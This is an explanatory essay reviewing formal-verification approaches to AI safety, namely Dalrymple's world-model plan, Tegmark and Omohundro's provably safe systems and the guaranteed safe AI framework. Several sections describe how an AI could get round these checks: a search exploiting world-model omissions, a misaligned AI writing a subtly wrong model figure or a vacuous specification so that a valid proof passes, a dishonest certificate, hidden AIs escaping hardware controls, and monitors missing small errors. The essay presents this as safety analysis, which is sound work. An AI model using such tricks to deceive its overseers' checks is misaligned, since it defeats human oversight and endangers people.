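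Dalrymple claimed that if any hypothesis failed, people would find out before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for model checking, because nobody deploys the policy without a proof. It is much less convincing for scientific and deontic sufficiency, because a world model can omit a danger that no reviewer thinks of, and the proof will then succeed despite the danger. Dalrymple later put the chance of the plan working in time at about 30%.

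### A theorem about strawberries

In a comment under Dalrymple's post, Soares reduced part of the plan to one theorem that someone might prove. People would build a world model with many levels, from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates, and interpret it as a convex set of models. The theorem would be that, under every model in the set, a certain policy very probably puts two strawberries, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, on a plate and has no other large-scale effect.

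The task is deliberately trivial in its effects but extremely hard to carry out. An AI able to copy a strawberry cell by cell could do many other things, and the theorem is meant to exclude them. As Soares explained it, the hope is that if a policy hides something harmful, the harm will show up in at least one model in the set, and the policy will fail the test. The set must still leave out enough extremely improbable events for some reasonable policy to pass.

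*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* listed this comment as a criticism, but as one reader pointed out, Soares had offered it as a restatement. He did add two difficulties that he considered obvious: finding such a policy is essentially the same task as building and aligning a very capable AI, and whatever finds the policy puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem.

That pressure can arise without a hostile AI. Suppose the model of the solar-panel robots leaves out the asbestos in old roofs. Drilling straight through a roof is quicker than working around it, and in the model it harms nobody, so a search for efficient policies will favour drilling. The proof will be valid, but the drilling will fill the street with asbestos dust. A policy chosen at random might never have drilled, but a search selects for whatever the model wrongly permits, and a stronger search finds more of it.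 The world model is as exposed to this kind of search as Yudkowsky's panel of experts, even if the proof checker is not.

Dalrymple's design contains a partial answer, although he does not appear to have replied to this point in the thread. A planner that has learned everything from the model has no way of knowing about asbestos, so it can exploit the error only by accident. Dalrymple did acknowledge that a clever enough AI might notice that the model is only an approximation and deduce how the real world must differ. He expected the model to have few flaws that would allow this, and thought the modellers could patch them.

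The isolation may also be hard to maintain. In Kolly and Segerie's description, language models trained on ordinary text supply the first ideas for the policy search. Those models have learned about asbestos and much else that the world model may omit. If one of them were misaligned, it could suggest a policy that exploits an omission, and the planner would refine that policy without detecting its purpose.

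Soares also thought the proposal depended mostly on the convex sets. He argued that if they can exclude harmful policies while admitting useful ones, it should be possible to show this in a toy example where every policy that satisfies the theorem is visibly milder than ordinary optimisation. By Soares's account, Dalrymple agreed and said he planned to demonstrate this.

### Can people read the specification?

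People are meant to catch errors like the asbestos one by reading the world model and the specification carefully. A commenter objected that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. The commenter argued that since people would have to rely on informal judgement to approve a specification anyway, they might as well have the AI refer directly to that judgement.

Dalrymple answered that informal judgement is inconsistent between people and within one person. He said a specification need only conservatively imply that some of the worst things stay within limits and that people keep a minimum of good things, such as resources for at least their previous standard of living. He compared this to law, where increasingly precise rules about what is definitely bad have done much to reduce bad behaviour.

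Dalrymple thought people could cope with the length of a specification. The right concepts might make it surprisingly short. Google's programmers had reviewed billions of lines of code, each line read by at least three people, and the code was highly reliable. AI assistants could help, but he warned that people would still need to understand the formal text, because language models' summaries are often untrue. He later added that several people should sign off on each requirement and that automated testers should search for holes.

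The comparison with Google seems too generous to me. Google's programmers also test their code, watch it run and fix what breaks, often after users have found the fault. People can test a specification in simulation, but only against a world model that may contain the same mistakes, and if the policy is powerful enough, they may be unable to correct anything after deployment.

### Schedule, cost and missing prototypes

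Kolly and Segerie included a fast roadmap, drawn up with Dalrymple:

- in the third quarter of 2023, small research projects;
- in the fourth quarter, first projects inside AI companies;
- in late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028, a formal commitment by the leading labs to invest more;
- by 2029, an international consortium to build the full system.

Dalrymple thought the world model would be among humanity's most significant science projects but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Delay might be a bigger drawback than the expense, since Kolly and Segerie estimated that the major labs would have to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, and possibly longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as a stakeholder and how much weight each receives, because the bargaining solver cannot determine either.

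They also expected the work to require AI systems more capable than those that can write papers for a leading machine learning conference. They regarded that ability as roughly the threshold at which AI can improve itself. If they were right, the tools for the plan would become available only once AI was already dangerous, which is Bensinger's earlier dilemma about weak and strong helpers. The labs would also need to be cooperating by then under a political agreement.

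*Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* (Turan, Collins and colleagues, 2023), which Dalrymple helped to write, suggested starting much smaller, with participatory budgeting and electricity grids. In the simplest version, experts write down what they think each option would lead to, and their predictions serve as the world model. Such a prototype could test the methods for finding out what people want and bargaining over it, but it would show almost nothing about whether anyone can prove things about a powerful AI.

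Kolly and Segerie's list included a more relevant test, a toy version of the video game Super Mario with an infra-Bayesian world model. Nobody had built it when one of the two reviewed their post nearly two years later. The reviewer's greatest concern was the lack of prototypes, because one should have existed by then unless it was hard to build, which would itself reveal a problem. A reader who had studied under Kosoy reported that neither the reader nor Kosoy could guess what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario was supposed to be.

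Another reviewer proposed a robot factory as the minimum useful test, arguing that if people could not use the method to build and run a provably safe factory, it was unlikely to give them AI systems worth having. The reviewer thought the method would fail this test. By then Dalrymple had skipped the roadmap's early stages and was directing Safeguarded AI, whose programme thesis had largely replaced the 2022 draft.

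## Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems, 2023

Dalrymple planned to build a model of the world first and then look for safe plans within it. In September 2023 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro started instead with programs and the machines that run them. In *Provably safe systems* they proposed that computers, and eventually DNA synthesisers and drones, should reject anything that lacks a proof that it meets human requirements. AI would write the programs and the proofs. Omohundro's earlier staged plan required each generation of AI to be safe before it helped to build the next, but the new proposal would let people use the work of an AI they did not trust.

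### The argument that proof is the only path

The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work. The argument has six main premises:

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood from true axioms. | Mathematical |
| 2. Checking a proof is cheap, even if finding it was hard. | Mathematical |
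| 3. AI will soon write verified code and proofs quickly and at scale. | Forecast |
| 4. People can model machines, and even societies, so precisely that whatever is impossible in the model cannot happen. | About the physical world |
| 5. If a system has no proof of safety, there is some way to make it unsafe. | Mathematical |
| 6. A powerful, hostile AI will find that way and use it. | Forecast |

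For the second premise, Tegmark and Omohundro pointed to a Python program of only 300 lines that checks proofs in Metamath, a formal proof language. For the third, they cited AI systems that had proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. This forecast has held up well in mathematics, where AI now writes long formal proofs such as OpenAI's Lean proof about fluid flow.

The fifth premise comes from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement that holds in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states. If the axioms describe it fully and it can't reach a bad state, a list of all the states it can reach proves this. But the list may be extremely long. A single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible states, so a safe system can have a proof that nobody will ever find.

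The sixth premise fails for systems protected by random keys, which security engineers rely on every day. Suppose a computer lets in anyone who has a certain random 128-bit key. Nobody can prove that intruders will never get in, because one of them might guess the key. But even a superintelligence would be very unlikely to guess it, since a machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average. People want a theorem that the odds of a break-in are tiny, but for most practical ciphers even that theorem depends on an unproved assumption, as Dai had pointed out in 2005.

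Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that infrastructure could in theory be safe without written proofs, but people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. It follows that only proof gives a guarantee, though this is nearly true by definition. They also made the stronger claim that proof is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. That claim requires the strongest form of the sixth premise, in which the adversary finds every gap, even one that only a lucky guess would reveal.

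### Turning a trained network into checked code

The proposal uses neural networks to learn skills, but generally not to carry them out. The steps are:

1. Developers train a network on a task.
2. People write a specification, with AI helping them notice what they have left out.
3. An AI turns what the network has learned into ordinary, readable code.
4. An AI proves that the code meets the specification.
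5. A small checker accepts or rejects the proof, and the hardware runs only code that passes.

The result is "proof-carrying code", an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program arrives with its proof attached.

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to replace the network because they thought its inner workings were too messy to verify. Simple verifiers that track only ranges can be imprecise even on basic arithmetic. If x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but such a verifier subtracts one range from the other and gets a range of −1 to 1. More careful methods track how quantities depend on one another, but a large network has an enormous number of these dependencies. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for existing tools to verify usefully. He maintains a popular tool for testing software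 and likes formal verification, but thinks its supporters promise too much.

The third step could work in two ways. An AI might write out what it knows, as a physicist writes down the laws of motion. Tegmark and Omohundro worried that this might require human-level AI, by which time it could be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could study the inner workings of the first one's network, which would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers.

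Tegmark gave an example in a talk called *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a small network to add binary numbers, and their software extracted the algorithm as Python. In outline, the method is the one children learn at school:

```
carry = 0
for each pair of digits a, b, starting from the right:
    total = a + b + carry
    write down the remainder when total is divided by 2
    carry = 1 if total is 2 or more, otherwise 0
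```

At each step, the total equals the digit written down plus twice the new carry. By induction, after n digits, the parts of the two numbers read so far add up to the answer written so far plus the carry times 2ⁿ. The code is therefore correct for numbers of any length, which no amount of testing could establish. Tegmark's group proved the code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

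In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) plotted about ten thousand internal states of the adding network and found four tight clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. The extraction software labels these clusters, writes the network's behaviour as a table, and searches for the shortest formula that fits. The method solved 32 of 62 simple tasks on lists of numbers. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples, solved 30 but failed on 13 that the method solved. Michaud and colleagues left out tasks that their networks had not learned perfectly, so the score measures only the extraction.

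People run the extracted code instead of the network, so the proof has to be about the code. This makes a mistake in extraction less dangerous, because if the software misreads the network, the code may be useless, but the checker will reject it unless it meets the specification.

The need for a specification is a bigger limitation. "The output is the sum of the inputs" fully specifies an adding program, but nobody can write a comparable specification for a good translation or a good medical diagnosis. For those tasks, people could prove only that a program stays within certain limits, for example that a translation program never sends its text over the internet. Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that human-readable software would ever match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so developers would still want to run some networks directly.

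By 2026 researchers could extract programs from somewhat larger models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a way to turn small networks, built like language models and trained on algorithmic puzzles, into short, readable programs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that methods that come with proofs were also still limited to small models.

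AI systems themselves have become surprisingly good at this kind of reading. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), an AI model called Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, and GPT-5.6 Sol translated the network back into Python code that matched it in every game state. But the network had started out as something like a program, and Astra had set only 4% of its weights, whereas ordinary training sets nearly all of them. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well AI systems can read networks that nobody designed.

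### Untrusted AI and Tegmark's vericoding

Omohundro defended the proposal at length in the comments on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which criticises this and related work. He said people could use untrusted AIs, running in untrusted data centres in untrusted countries, to build things they could fully trust. They would give the AI a precise problem, demand a solution with a proof, and check the proof themselves. Yudkowsky's 2013 exception for a superintelligence that can break out of its sandbox still applies, both while the AI is learning and while it writes code.

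In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) named the method "vericoding": a person writes the specification, and an AI writes both the code and the proof. He urged developers not to deploy their most powerful networks at all. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark said, nobody would put Bengio in the rocket to steer, but they would ask him to code the method and then verify it. Success rates at the time ranged from 27% to 82%, depending on the programming language. Tegmark's group was also working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

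Tegmark also conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be turned into code. Cats can't code anything they know, while people can code a modest fraction. If this is right, superintelligent AI would be easier to control in one respect than today's systems. But the only evidence so far is this comparison between two species, and people still can't write down how they recognise a face. An AI that could turn nearly all its knowledge into code would presumably also be one of the most dangerous to run.

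### A virus blocked at each step

Verified software doesn't stop anyone from running unverified software. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore extended the proposal to hardware, using a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In it, terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it, release it from AI-controlled drones, and publicise the attack with AI on social media. The paper would put a check at every stage:

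- The AI that designs molecules produces only designs that are provably safe for humans.
- Data-centre chips run only AI programs that carry a certification of safety.
- Chip factories sell only chips that enforce this.
- DNA synthesisers and drones operate only with a proof of safety.
- Social media accounts need proof that a human is behind them.

A "provable contract", meaning secure hardware that checks formal conditions before it allows a physical action, would control each device. If somebody tampered with the chip, it would erase its cryptographic keys and stop working. The same hardware could give an AI an expiry date or restrict it to one location. Chips could also require a steady supply of digital tokens, so the issuer could shut the AI down by withholding them. Governments would set the standards, much as they do for new drugs, and the hardware would enforce them automatically.

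Making an attacker get past several checks is a strength, but the checks work only on equipment that has them. Omohundro observed in 2024 that a capable open model could already run on a $90 Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. When a reader suggested that a hostile AI could build its own factories underground or off the planet, he agreed that hidden AIs were potentially a huge problem. His long-term designs require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he expected the years before that to be the most dangerous.

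### A proof binds only the model it is about

According to the paper, people need to understand only the specifications and the proof checker. This is nearly right for a program, although they also need an accurate description of the programming language. For a drone, they must also judge a world model that covers the motors, the weather and whatever is below the drone.

Dickson built his critique around this gap, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA's engineers used formal verification to rule out errors in the design of a landing computer, but nobody proved that the rover would land. Dickson cited estimates that about half of all Mars missions had failed and that software accounted for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate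 only from about 50% to about 40%.

Dickson expected the problem to be far worse for biology. In 2022 researchers simulated a very simple cell, made of two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a new virus might take years to cause harm. Simulating a particular body also requires measuring it first. Google's scientists needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map one millionth of a human brain, which suggests about 1.4 million petabytes for the whole organ. Dickson added that even with a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser, a buyer could not easily confirm that the machine they received matches the one described in the proof.

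MIRI later made the same objection with an example that doesn't involve biology. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, it asks readers to imagine a proof, based on a computer's circuit diagram, that a program cannot change memory cell 2. An attacker then uses Rowhammer, rapidly changing the neighboring cells 1 and 3 until the electrical disturbance flips the bit in cell 2, without ever writing to cell 2 itself. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but one of them, that a cell changes only when a program writes to it, is false for real memory chips.

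Hatfield-Dodds concluded that a world model moves the safety problem rather than solving it, because somebody must now show that the model matches reality. He would rather people listed specific threats and asked why each would or wouldn't succeed. Moving the problem can still be useful because it puts engineers' assumptions in writing, so other people can challenge ones that might otherwise go unnoticed until something breaks.

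### Omohundro's and Goldhaber's answers

Omohundro had already cited Rowhammer as a reason to extend proofs further. Engineers describe a chip in layers, with digital logic on top of circuits and circuits on top of electromagnetism. Rowhammer can defeat a proof that covers only the digital layer. In his replies to Dickson, Omohundro proposed modelling the electrical layer too, working out every pattern of memory access that flips bits, and having AI rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns. This would stop Rowhammer if the electrical model were right, but an attacker might then look for a flaw in that model.

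He thought the layers end in known physics. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together predict every experiment under everyday conditions, so an adversary would need something like a black hole to escape them. A critic answered that the weak points lie between the layers. Engineers get from particle physics to steel or water using approximations chosen for each case and tuned to experiments, and someone who knew only the fundamental laws could not work out how water freezes under pressure. The critic's argument seems better, because a proof about a bridge starts from a figure for the strength of steel that comes from laboratory tests.

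Omohundro was more persuasive about simulation. Proving something about a physical system often doesn't require simulating it in detail, though Dickson assumed it did. For example, a frictionless weight on a spring of stiffness k has a constant total energy E. When the weight is a distance x from its resting point, the spring stores energy ½kx², which can't exceed E. This proves, without any simulation, that the weight never moves further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With E = 1 joule and k = 200 newtons per metre, the limit is 10 centimetres. But nobody knows of a similar quantity that limits how ill a virus can make someone.

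He added, as Yudkowsky had about chips, that designers can choose systems that are easy to verify. This weakens Young's more theoretical objection, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, but designers only need to verify the systems they choose to build.

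There are already partial successes. In 2015, researchers published a formal verification of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. A commenter noted that the researchers had to assume planes respond correctly to instructions and don't break down.

Omohundro's favourite comparison was with the world's five million bridges, nearly all of which stand because engineers follow good rules. He argued that an AI could prove that its design follows the same rules. Another reader objected that those rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand, but that someone who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules had missed. Soares had warned Dalrymple about the same adversarial pressure. Omohundro agreed that current practice would fail against powerful adversaries and said that the models must include those adversaries.

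The discussion then turned to the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit it. A reader asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. A power source never fails on a circuit diagram, but a model at the level of basic physics would be hopelessly complicated. Omohundro answered that people can't prevent physical failures in general, but can put accurate limits on their probability and the damage. This goal is sensible but much weaker than making harm impossible.

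In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) suggested designing a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick, a test small enough to settle part of the argument. In an ordinary lock, the part that senses the key's shape also checks whether it is correct, so a lockpicker can feel for the right positions one at a time. Omohundro wanted to separate sensing from checking, so that nothing a lockpicker can reach reveals the correct key. Any such proof would hold only against a stated class of attackers, and someone would still have to decide whether that class includes, for instance, an attacker using a fake key with motors and pressure sensors.

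Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that no one would build a lock proven to resist picking. For Goldhaber to win, there must be a formally verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and experts must then try and fail to pick the lock. Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the six months after the bet. He needs a chance of about 9% to break even. His revised estimate is better evidence of how much effort people have put in than of whether such a proof is possible.

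### Which problems the objection touches

The objection affects the paper's goals very unevenly, depending on how much of the world each proof has to describe:

| Goal | What the proof must describe | Force of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Show that code meets its specification | A programming language | Very little |
| Keep intruders out of a computer | The software, and the hardware beneath it | Little against software attacks, more against attacks like Rowhammer |
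| Give an AI an expiry date or a fixed location | Chips, clocks and positioning signals | Moderate |
| Detect all tampering with a device | Every physical attack within the attacker's means | Strong |
| Write contracts that make a society work better | How people and companies behave | Very strong |
| Show that a molecule is harmless to humans | Human bodies, over years | Strongest |

Even software is easy to prove safe only when the proof is about the program itself. A programmer who supports proof-carrying code pointed out that a program can be secure against intruders and still harm others, perhaps by sending a series of innocent-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. A proof that ruled this out would have to describe every other system on the internet.

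In his replies to Dickson, Omohundro proposed a weaker requirement for DNA synthesisers that avoids most of the biology. The machine would not need to work out which sequences are dangerous. A government body or safety committee could digitally sign sequences it considers safe, and the machine would make only those. The proof would then cover the signature check and the tamper detection. This is much more practical than the paper's proposal, which required the AI's designs to be "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds had said that meeting that requirement would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

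However, it leaves the biological judgement to the committee, which can make mistakes that no proof will catch. A strict list would also hinder research. In the discussion of the lock, Hatfield-Dodds challenged readers to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies how to prevent the synthesis of dangerous DNA.

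## The guaranteed safe AI framework, 2024

At the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Dalrymple and Tegmark found that their plans had much in common with those of two senior AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Six months later all four co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which groups these plans under the name "guaranteed safe AI" and sets out what they share.

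The paper has 17 authors. Dalrymple, by then at ARIA, and Joar Skalse of Oxford led the drafting, and the core authors included Omohundro and Christian Szegedy, who worked on AI mathematicians at xAI. Ben Goldhaber, who took the bet on the unpickable lock, helped coordinate the project. None of the authors gave MIRI as an affiliation. Hatfield-Dodds, on the other side of that bet, attended the drafting workshop but turned down co-authorship because he didn't believe the central claims. He explained this in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the paper by one of its co-authors.

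Dalrymple and colleagues wanted powerful AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and thought testing could not show that a system met them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues took bridge building as their model of progress. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, though engineers reached that rate without formal proofs of the kind the paper describes.

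### What counts as a guarantee

A guaranteed safe AI system, in the paper's formal definition, has four parts:

- a policy π, which chooses the AI's actions;
- a world model m, which gives the probabilities of what happens after each action, or a credal set where people can't settle on one distribution;
- a specification ψ, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of policy and world model;
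- a verifier, which calculates or estimates ψ(π, m).

The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls in a permitted range. If ψ measures the chance of serious harm, for example, a society might permit anything up to one in a million. The authors thought public deliberation should ideally set that limit.

The strongest result a verifier can give is a proof that the policy always meets the specification. A proven upper limit on the probability of a violation also counts, as does an estimate of that limit that approaches the right answer as computing power grows. Such an estimate may be badly wrong when someone relies on it, so "guaranteed" here includes some fairly weak assurances.

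The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. A verifier cannot confirm that the model does this, because the verifier works only from the model.

### The three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues ranked ways of building a world model, a specification and a verifier by how much safety each approach would provide if it worked, regardless of how likely it is to work.

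| Part | Scale | Near the bottom | Near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 to 5 | Level 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | Level 4: a model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics |
| Specification | 0 to 7 | Level 1: human judges go by their intuitions | Level 6: people write formal rules that cover safety comprehensively |
| Verifier | 0 to 10 | Level 1: improvised tests | Level 9: a proven upper limit on the chance of failure |

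At level 5 of the world-model scale, a system needs no model because its specification holds in every possible world. For example, the rule that a heater runs exactly when the reading is 20 degrees or lower holds in any room. A level 7 specification captures everything people might want in every context, which is roughly what Friendly AI needed. At level 10 of the proof scale, the proof must also be short enough for people to read. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" describes level 9 as sufficient for formal proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check them.

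The amount of writing AI does differs between the world model, the specification and the proof. Language models could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that includes random choices. At level 3, human experts then audit all of it. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" places models that engineers write by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5, but expresses doubt that anyone could write an accurate enough model of the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem that way. For specifications, level 5 has AI write the pieces and people audit each one, while at level 6 people write the rules themselves. AI could also criticise a draft specification, or find cases where two drafts disagree. The scales therefore tend to rank human-written models and specifications above AI-written ones, but a proof's rank doesn't depend on who wrote it.

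The difficulty of writing a specification and a world model varies across the paper's examples. For translating a program from C into Rust, the specification requires the new program to do what the old one did, but without certain kinds of security flaw, and the world model covers only the program's inputs and what an attacker can do. For a medical AI, the specification is to "precisely diagnose diseases", which states the aim but is far from a formal definition, and the world model has to describe the human body.

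An appendix makes a more serious attempt to define harm. An action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than some default, and a different action would have left them better off. If the default is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a robot that leaves someone at 0.5 when it could have left them at 0.9 has harmed them. If the default were 0.4, the same action would be harmless, so whoever sets the default largely decides what counts as harm. The appendix describes the definition as a starting point, and applying it in a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

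### A certificate worked in full

When an AI finds a proof, supplying a certificate often helps. A certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies that a property holds. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime. Certificates can also establish bounds on a probability.

Suppose the pressure in a tank starts at 2. Every second it goes up by 1 or down by 1, with equal probability. If it reaches 0 the process stops safely, and if it reaches 100 the tank bursts. An AI submits the function

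V(x) = x/100

as a certificate that the chance of a burst is at most 2%. The checker confirms that V is never negative, that V(100) = 1, and that for every pressure x between 0 and 100,

½V(x + 1) + ½V(x − 1) = V(x).

The last line means that V never rises on average. The limit follows from these facts:

1. V starts at 2/100, or 0.02, so its average after any number of steps is at most 0.02.
2. Let p be the probability that the tank has burst by then. V equals 1 in those cases, so they alone contribute p to the average.
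3. V is never negative, so the other cases can't bring the average back down. Therefore p is at most 0.02.

This holds after any number of steps, so the chance that the tank ever bursts is at most 2%. (For this tank it is exactly 2%.)

Finding V requires a search, but checking it takes one line of algebra. A dishonest AI might offer V(x) = (x/100)² instead, which would seem to limit the risk to 0.04%. But its average value one step later is (x² + 1)/10,000, which is higher than its current value of x²/10,000, so the checker rejects it. Two governments that distrust each other could both run this check, which is one reason the researchers hoped certificates would help with treaties.

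Mathematicians call the sequence of values that such a V takes a supermartingale. For systems too complicated for a straight line, researchers have trained neural networks to serve as V. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) does this for programs that make random choices. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) includes the example of an inverted pendulum, a rod that a neural network controller must keep upright despite random disturbances. The method trains V on samples of the pendulum's motion, then verifies V by calculating ranges of possible values, so a mistake in training can't produce a false limit.

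An AI that writes certificates may therefore fail often without being dangerous. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same division in Amit and colleagues' Self-Proving Models (2025), where the checker must resist false claims from every possible prover, while the model only has to convince the checker often enough across a range of questions.

Now suppose the pressure in the real tank goes up 51% of the time. With r = 49/51, the chance of a burst is

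(1 − r²)/(1 − r¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.078.

The true risk is about 7.8%, nearly four times the limit. The proof is still valid for the tank in the model, and the checker accepts it. If the model had contained the right figure, the checker would have rejected V, because V would rise by 0.0002 per step on average.

### An AI that writes the model or the specification

The only error in the tank example is one number in the world model. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* had already objected that proofs apply to models and not to the world. The problem is worse if an AI writes the model, because the AI may make it wrong on purpose. An AI that wanted the tank to burst could write 50% where it knew the figure was 51%, and then supply a valid proof without having to deceive the proof checker.

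A specification can contain the same sort of trick. The pressure starts at an even number and changes by 1 each second, so it can only reach 100 after an even number of seconds. If a rule forbids the tank from bursting after an odd number of seconds, a valid proof can therefore show that the risk of breaking it is zero. The trick would be obvious in a one-line specification, but a reviewer could easily miss a condition that never applies among thousands of others.

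Supporters of the framework accept much of this. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues against having AI fully automate world modelling, because people would then be exposed to the AI's mistakes and to deliberate scheming. It proposes that AI write the proofs, but that human experts build the world model with help from narrow AI systems, much as programmers already use coding assistants.

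Dalrymple and colleagues also gave a general answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argued that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such plans are possible, the world must be predictable enough for an accurate model to exist. I think this is right, but the model might exist only inside the dangerous AI, in a form that nobody can read.

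### Auditing the model and comparing rivals

Human audit is the most direct reply. Experts read the model and the specification, and AI assistants help by looking for surprising consequences. This should catch a missing component or a rule that never applies, but it is less useful for catching a wrong number that looks plausible. An auditor can see that the model uses 50%, but has to watch the tank to find out that the correct figure is 51%. After n steps, the observed share of upward steps typically differs from the true share by about 0.5/√n. The auditor needs about 10,000 steps to reduce that error to half a percentage point, which is half the difference between 50% and 51%.

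The model doesn't have to commit itself to a number, however. It could say only that the chance of going up is somewhere between 49% and 51%. The function

V(x) = (1 − rˣ)/(1 − r¹⁰⁰), with r = 49/51,

then works as a certificate for the whole range, even if the chance varies from step to step. V increases with x, so a lower chance of going up can only reduce its average. The proven limit is 7.8%, and auditors have to decide only whether the range is wide enough. Formal methods researchers call a model like this a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything the real system might do and some things it won't. If the true figure is 52%, though, the range has left it out, and the real risk is 14.8%.

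In a reply to critics, the co-author applied this to viruses. Dickson had assumed that a proof about a virus would require simulating a whole body. The co-author instead suggested comparing each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius to see whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the co-author conceded that the full scheme is too hard at present. It improves on simulating a body but covers only one way of doing harm, since cholera bacteria, for example, make people ill without entering their cells.

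People are harder to overapproximate. The 2024 paper suggests modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours and requiring a policy that is safe for all of them. A commenter on the reply asked how anyone could do this for human psychology, given that the framework is meant for AIs capable of exploiting it. The post says the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for things like electrical grids and supply chains. This restriction is sensible, but it excludes much of what people use AI for.

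If nobody can be sure which model is right, another option is to keep several and listen to the pessimistic ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compared this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote may overrule that member. Taking the most alarming prediction is safe, but gives every far-fetched theory a veto. Their method multiplies each theory's plausibility, given the data so far, by the chance of harm it predicts, and uses the prediction of whichever theory scores highest. For three made-up theories:

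| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| C | 1% | 40% | 0.40% |

The weighted average is 0.94%. The cautious method selects B and sets the limit at 5%. If C is the true theory, this limit is far too low. But data tends to raise the plausibility of the true theory, and Bengio and colleagues proved that with enough independent observations, the limit will be at least as high as the true chance of harm.

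The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and it holds only if the true theory is among the candidates. If a single AI wrote all three candidate theories, it could have left out the same danger each time, and asking it for a hundred more theories wouldn't help. Rival teams or independently trained AIs might notice the omission. The method also needs a source of data about harm, which the paper leaves for later work.

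### Monitors, backups and weaker AIs

A model may also fail in use, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggested a run-time monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicted. If the two differ, a simpler and more trustworthy controller takes over. In a self-driving car, this backup would have to bring the car to a safe stop, because just switching off the main controller on a motorway would not be enough.

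A monitor would catch large errors quickly, but the error in the tank example is small and takes about 10,000 steps to detect. A tank that starts at 2 and goes up 51% of the time empties or bursts after only about 290 steps on average. Someone who monitored many similar tanks could pool the data. Even then, if a policy behaves exactly as predicted until it does something irreversible, the monitor can't detect the problem beforehand.

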